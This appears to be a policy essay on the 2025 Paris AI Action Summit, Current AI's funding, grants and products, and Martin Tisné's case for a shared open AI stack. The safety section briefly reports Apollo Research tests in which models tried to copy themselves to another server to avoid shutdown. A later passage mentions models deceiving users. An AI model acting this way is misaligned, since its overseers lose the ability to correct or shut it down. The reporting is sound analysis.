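Complaints about safety began long before the summit. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that France had "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control in order to promote its own vision of AI governance. France also renamed the event from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit, which worried some safety researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *From safety to action*. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said people concerned about the issue thought France had downgraded safety.

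Trust and safety had its own envoy and theme in Paris, so some critics exaggerate when they say the organisers pushed safety out to side events. But safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley Park, and in Paris it was one theme of five, with sessions running in parallel so nobody could attend them all. The agenda didn't mention the possibility of AI escaping human control. The final statement's paragraph on safety praises the earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, and promises further work only on transparency and information integrity.

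Bouverot replied that France was broadening the conversation. She argued that talking about safety tends to focus people on risks, and that AI companies had already made plenty of commitments, which now needed streamlining. On loss of control, she said there was "no evidence of that risk today". The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs took a different position. In a memo that covered the summit, it described ambitious international work on trust in AI, including work on the most extreme risks, as indispensable.

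The case for a broader agenda is reasonable, since bias, fraud and job losses already affect people. The claim about evidence was hard to defend even then. Two months earlier, Apollo Research had reported that leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server when they faced shutdown in a fictional test scenario. The test was contrived, but it still provided limited evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who led an international scientific report on AI safety published just before the summit, thought that losing control could be severe enough to justify precautions even without a scientific consensus.

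### Industry and the public interest

The other main criticism is that the summit put French and European industry ahead of the public. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, said the summit looked like an attempt to hold a French industry fair. Tech Policy Press' *Civil society the necessary counterpower in AI governance* observed that world leaders centred their speeches on promoting innovation in their own countries. The press kit partly supports this view, since it advertises France's start-ups, tax credits and low-carbon electricity for several pages before it reaches the summit's aims.

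Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She defended the summit by saying it would also produce two concrete initiatives, a foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI. The organisers also pointed to the 800 companies and civil society organisations they had consulted.

Both initiatives went ahead, so the public interest was more than a slogan. But France also announced more than €109 billion of investment in its AI sector, according to CSIS, which is over 250 times what Current AI had at its launch. Commercial investment and philanthropic funding aren't directly comparable, since investors expect their money back. Still, a gap that large suggests that public-interest AI, although it was Tisné's whole job at the summit, was a secondary aim of the event.

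### What Tisné has said about AI risk

Tisné's public statements from this period are mostly about who holds power over AI and who benefits from it. He told Kahn that the market "could go either way", with AI concentrating power in a few companies with proprietary models or open models spreading it more widely. He preferred small models partly for safety, because developers can more easily check that they don't amplify biases or discriminate. He didn't discuss the worry that a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have found harmful uses for it.

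Tisné often reasons about AI from the history of social media. In the launch announcement for Current AI, he referred to "the harms of unchecked tech development", and on Bluesky that week he asked what people would have done differently in 2010 had they known how social media would affect democracy and society. The comparison supports acting early, while the market is still taking shape. It is less useful for dangers that have no precedent in social media, such as an AI system that resists its operators.

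In context, his line about society remaining in control is about whether AI helps women find work, speeds up the search for treatments and makes opportunities more equal. He doesn't discuss AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe in any of these statements, and they don't show whether he thinks either is likely. Serving under Bouverot is not evidence that he shared her scepticism.

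## Current AI and the case for a shared open AI stack

Tisné founded Current AI, which launched on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, with $400 million in commitments. It makes grants and builds products, and it aims to give everyone a free, open alternative to AI owned by private companies. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, calls this a "public option".

Current AI's launch release lists its core partners as the French government, AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the MacArthur, McGovern and Ford foundations. It also lists nine "country partners", including France, but they seem mainly to have endorsed the project. Governments such as Chile, Finland and Nigeria pledged to support it and to promote AI in the public interest, but the release mentions no sums. By May 2025 ten governments, now including India, had signed a charter to that effect, according to the French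 foreign ministry's memo *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

The $400 million was to come from governments, companies and philanthropies together, as Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* reported at the time, though people sometimes credit France with all of it. The best estimate is that France promised about a quarter. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, from July 2026, puts the French share at €100 million, and other outlets say $100 million. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, told the Assemblée nationale in March 2025 about a public-private foundation with €400 million in total, and the foreign ministry repeats that total, but neither gives a French share. Both also give the total in euros, while the launch release gave it in dollars.

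Current AI's initial $400 million was meant to be a start. MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives the target as $2.5 billion over five years. The total was "over $400 million" in July 2025, and The Next Web still reported commitments of just over $400 million a year later. By then, more than a quarter of the five years had passed, and Current AI had about 16% of its target, nearly all of it committed on launch day.

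The release divides the work into three areas:

- Data: wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as health, education and media
- Openness: open standards and tools that people can adapt
- Accountability: transparency, auditing and public engagement

President Macron's emphasis differed somewhat from Tisné's. In his launch statement, Macron promised partners computing power as well as data, and said Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". Tisné saw data as the bottleneck, and had told Kahn that countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think. A fund can support both aims, but a data centre near Paris and a speech dataset in Nairobi would compete for the same money.

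### Sixteen months to the first grant

Current AI (2025) advertised for its first chief executive on 16 July, five months after the launch, and Bdeir took the post in January 2026. She had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and earlier founded littleBits, an educational hardware company. Tisné was interim chair before becoming chair of the board, the title the Groupe d'études géopolitiques gives him. The long search probably contributed to the slow start.

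Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems.

That is 0.8% of the commitments. The percentage is a little unfair, because donors usually pay pledges over several years and Current AI also spends money on its own products. But if Current AI had planned to spend $400 million evenly over five years, it would have spent over $100 million by June 2026, and the grants are about 3% of that. Humanity AI, another pooled fund, awarded $8 million to its first grantees in May 2026 and committed $10 million more to an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in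 New Grants* (2026).

The Next Web reports that Bdeir rejected the question of whether $3.2 million could make a difference. "Scale is not always the measure," she said, and called that way of thinking the "Big Tech paradigm". This is a good answer for the grants themselves, since a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for the first decent speech dataset in a language that no company thinks worth the trouble. It's a weaker answer for the organisation as a whole, which promised "large-scale initiatives" in its launch release and set itself a target of $2.5 billion.

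The grants also raise the question of who should control data about a group, which Tisné had worked on at Luminate. Bdeir said that for some Indigenous languages, missionaries' Bible translations become training data before the community has agreed. She admitted that none of the grantees has fully worked out who owns the data they collect, but she wants them to consider the question from the start.

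### The products

Current AI and the Indian government's language unit developed Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Anyone may copy the design. The device suits a farmer who has no signal and speaks little English, but even if it works in a demonstration, someone still has to manufacture, distribute and repair it.

Alpha Chat, a chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026, is a more direct test of the idea of a shared stack. Ten organisations, among them Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as safety tools or computing power. It uses Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed. Apertus is unusually open because its developers published the training data and methods as well as the model.

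EPFL, one of those universities, describes Alpha Chat in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The chatbot shows users how much time and energy they have used, lets them delete all their data with one click, and has a view that displays each tool as it is used. It doesn't present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. These choices are sensible, and a company that sells advertising might not make them.

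EPFL calls Alpha Chat an experimental prototype, the first milestone in a twelve-month effort to build an easy-to-use product entirely from open components. Current AI chose Apertus for its openness, governance, data provenance and multilingual ability. EPFL does not list general ability among the criteria. Alpha Chat is therefore good evidence that open components can be combined quickly, but it hardly shows that people would choose the resulting product over a commercial chatbot.

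Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI, a Japanese company, to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries that the big models serve poorly. In early July 2026 it released a map of open-source AI. Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, reports that the first version covers 421 products from 228 organisations in detail, with another 24,400 items still to sort. Willison, a software developer, was more excited by the underlying data than by the map, and Current AI released that data for anyone to reuse. This may be the most useful of Current AI's products for other funders, who can look up what already exists before paying for it again.

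Neither EPFL nor The Next Web reports how many people use Alpha Chat or Suno Sutra. Press coverage is sparse after July 2026, so Current AI may well have made more grants since. Audited accounts would show what the products cost and how much of the $400 million the donors have paid.

### What Tisné means by sovereignty

Tisné published the argument behind all this in February 2026, with the next AI summit, in Delhi, in mind. The essay is Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), and it starts from the AI stack, the layers needed to run an AI application. He counts four:

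- infrastructure, meaning the chips and the cloud services that run on them
- models, such as GPT-4 or Claude
- data, for training the models and running them
- applications, where people meet the model

A farmer might photograph a dying plant and ask an app on her phone what is wrong with it. The app sends the picture to a model, which recognises the disease only if the data included her crop and understands her question only if the data included her language. The model runs on chips that may be in another country. Her government could own the app and collect the data fairly cheaply, and it could adapt somebody else's model, but it almost certainly couldn't make the chips.

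Tisné's first premise is that almost no country can control every layer, and that only the United States and China can even aspire to it. This seems right, and if anything he is generous to those two, since American companies rely on factories in Taiwan for many of their best chips. France illustrates the difficulty even for a rich country that is trying hard. Of the €109 billion in AI investment it announced at the Paris summit, €50 billion is to come from MGX, an Emirati fund, and €6 billion from Amazon, according to the foreign ministry's memo. Foreign investors are therefore to supply more than half of the money for what French ministers present as a step towards autonomy.

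His second premise is that open layers make a country less dependent. He defines open AI as models that people can freely use, study, modify and share. He therefore sees AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on, as a matter of resilience, and thinks a country should share what it can and own what it can. He also thinks governments focus too much on building data centres and too little on what will run in them.

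If a hospital rents a closed model, the supplier can raise the price, change the model or cut off access. A hospital with its own copy of an open model can keep using it, but the copy ages, and the hospital still relies on somebody to release a better one. Companies that give models away to win market share can stop once they have won it. Tisné also acknowledges that large companies pay for the open-source software they use most, while volunteers maintain many of the smaller components that everything else depends on. This arrangement is fragile, so his call for investment in open source is essential to the argument, because openness makes a country resilient only if someone pays for the upkeep.

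Tisné asks governments to go through the AI stack and decide which parts they must control, which they should open up, and where the risk of relying on a foreign supplier is smaller than the cost of replacing it. He does not want every layer open or every dependency removed. He cites Britain's open banking policy as a precedent, in which the state exercised sovereignty by opening a market.

### Are models becoming commodities?

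The third premise is that models are becoming commodities, so it matters little whose you buy. Tisné writes that this is happening "for comparable capabilities", which makes the claim close to true by definition, since two models that can do the same things are easy to swap. He needs the stronger claim that many suppliers, including open ones, already offer models that can do what most public services require. He makes an exception for frontier models, which he says still differ in important ways, and argues that elsewhere the value lies in the product and the local data.

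A made-up example shows how much the exception matters. Suppose an open model passes 65% of a set of tasks and the best closed model passes 85%, but the open model costs a tenth as much per attempt.

For everyday uses, numbers like these would support Tisné, because the open model costs roughly an eighth as much for each task it passes. If a ministry wants to sort letters or draft routine replies, and a clerk can spot a bad answer quickly, the cheaper model is probably the better buy. The ministry can send difficult cases to a stronger model.

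A model that is nearly as good on single tasks can be far worse on long ones, which would matter to a country that relied on it to secure its power grid. The open model fails more than twice as often as the closed one, 35% of the time against 15%. If a job consists of five such tasks that must all succeed, and failures are independent, the open model finishes the job about 12% of the time and the closed one about 44%. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true gap may be smaller, but the open model would still do worse.

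Real gaps can be narrower. Laetitia Saint-Paul, the deputy who chaired Chappaz's hearing in March 2025, mentioned a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was supposed to perform as well as American ones at a much lower cost. A cheap rival like this supports the commodity premise, but it complicates Tisné's political case because it comes from one of the two countries he wants everyone else to depend on less. He could fairly reply that a government with its own copy of the model doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using it.

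*France 2030* (2026), a press release from the French government's Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, says that the foreign models Africa depends on exclude 88% of its local languages. For people who speak those languages, most models are useless and one that worked would be very valuable. This counts against the premise that models are commodities, but it supports Tisné's proposal to pay for data.

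His case is strong on data. He points out that the computing power a given sum buys has doubled about every two years for a decade, while methods of sharing personal data that people trust have largely stalled. Current AI's map fits this picture, with 266 software tools but only 50 datasets, though the mappers may have started with the tools. His example is a cure for breast cancer, which would require patients to share treatment records and probably genetic data. They won't do so if they expect an insurer to use the information against them. But finding a cure is also extremely demanding, so it may well need frontier models along with the data, and the frontier exception could therefore cover some of the uses he cares about most.

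### A non-aligned stack

Tisné concludes from these premises that middle powers should stop trying to build complete national stacks and share a global one that is open, resilient and "non-aligned". The term comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, the countries that tried to stay out of both Cold War camps. He distinguishes it from AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its designers intend. A stack that belongs to no bloc could still run a model that deceives its users, and the essay offers little on that problem. Open models let more researchers look for such faults, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards.

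Tisné says the project needs three things: platforms for cooperation, tools and investment, and new forms of cooperation between governments. He says the first two already exist. His example of a platform is Current AI, so he is partly making the case for an organisation he chairs. But he adds that such platforms need resources to match the task, which Current AI doesn't yet have.

Tisné writes that France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco have more in common on AI than divides them. All five buy from the same few companies, but France also has its own AI companies to promote. Chappaz told deputies that the country must become a designer and leader of AI and not just a consumer. In May 2026 the French government's investment office announced that it wanted to build a "third bloc" for AI, and that the next phase of its programme for AI pioneers would open in partnership with Current AI.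 A third bloc is nearly the opposite of non-alignment. If Nigeria ends up depending on French models instead of American ones, it will have more choice than before, but it won't have the shared stack that Tisné describes.

### Foreign chips and corporate money

Open models still depend on hardware. Even Apertus, among the most independent language models, was trained on a Swiss public supercomputer that uses chips from the American company Nvidia. Only 20 of the 421 products in Current AI's map are hardware. A government could therefore put pressure on a middle power by restricting its access to chips, even if the other layers of its AI stack were open.

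Tisné's framework allows for this, since he accepts that some dependence is "temporarily inevitable". A foreign company can suspend a cloud account overnight, but chips that a country has already bought keep working for years. Small models need fewer chips, and a device like Suno Sutra needs no data centre once it reaches its user. The shared stack therefore protects modest uses reasonably well, but gives much less protection to anything that needs thousands of new chips every year. Tisné's argument would be more convincing if he said how long a country could manage if the supply of chips stopped.

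The other objection is about funding, because Google and Salesforce are core partners of a fund meant to offer an alternative to large technology companies. Fidji Simo, then on OpenAI's board, was one of eleven industry figures who signed an open letter supporting it. Bdeir answers that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", so they expect no return. That rules out one kind of influence, but staff could still avoid projects that would annoy a donor whose next cheque they need. Google also benefits when someone else pays to create public datasets, whether or not it has any say over the grants.

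Current AI's choices so far look fairly independent. It built its chatbot on a Swiss public model and is paying for audit tools that somebody could eventually use on Google's products. But Hugging Face and Sakana AI, both listed as supporters at the launch, have since become partners in its products. That may be fine, since the field is small and both have useful skills, but Current AI should publish how it chose them and whether any money changed hands. Its independence would face a harder test if one of its grantees audited a Google system and found something embarrassing.
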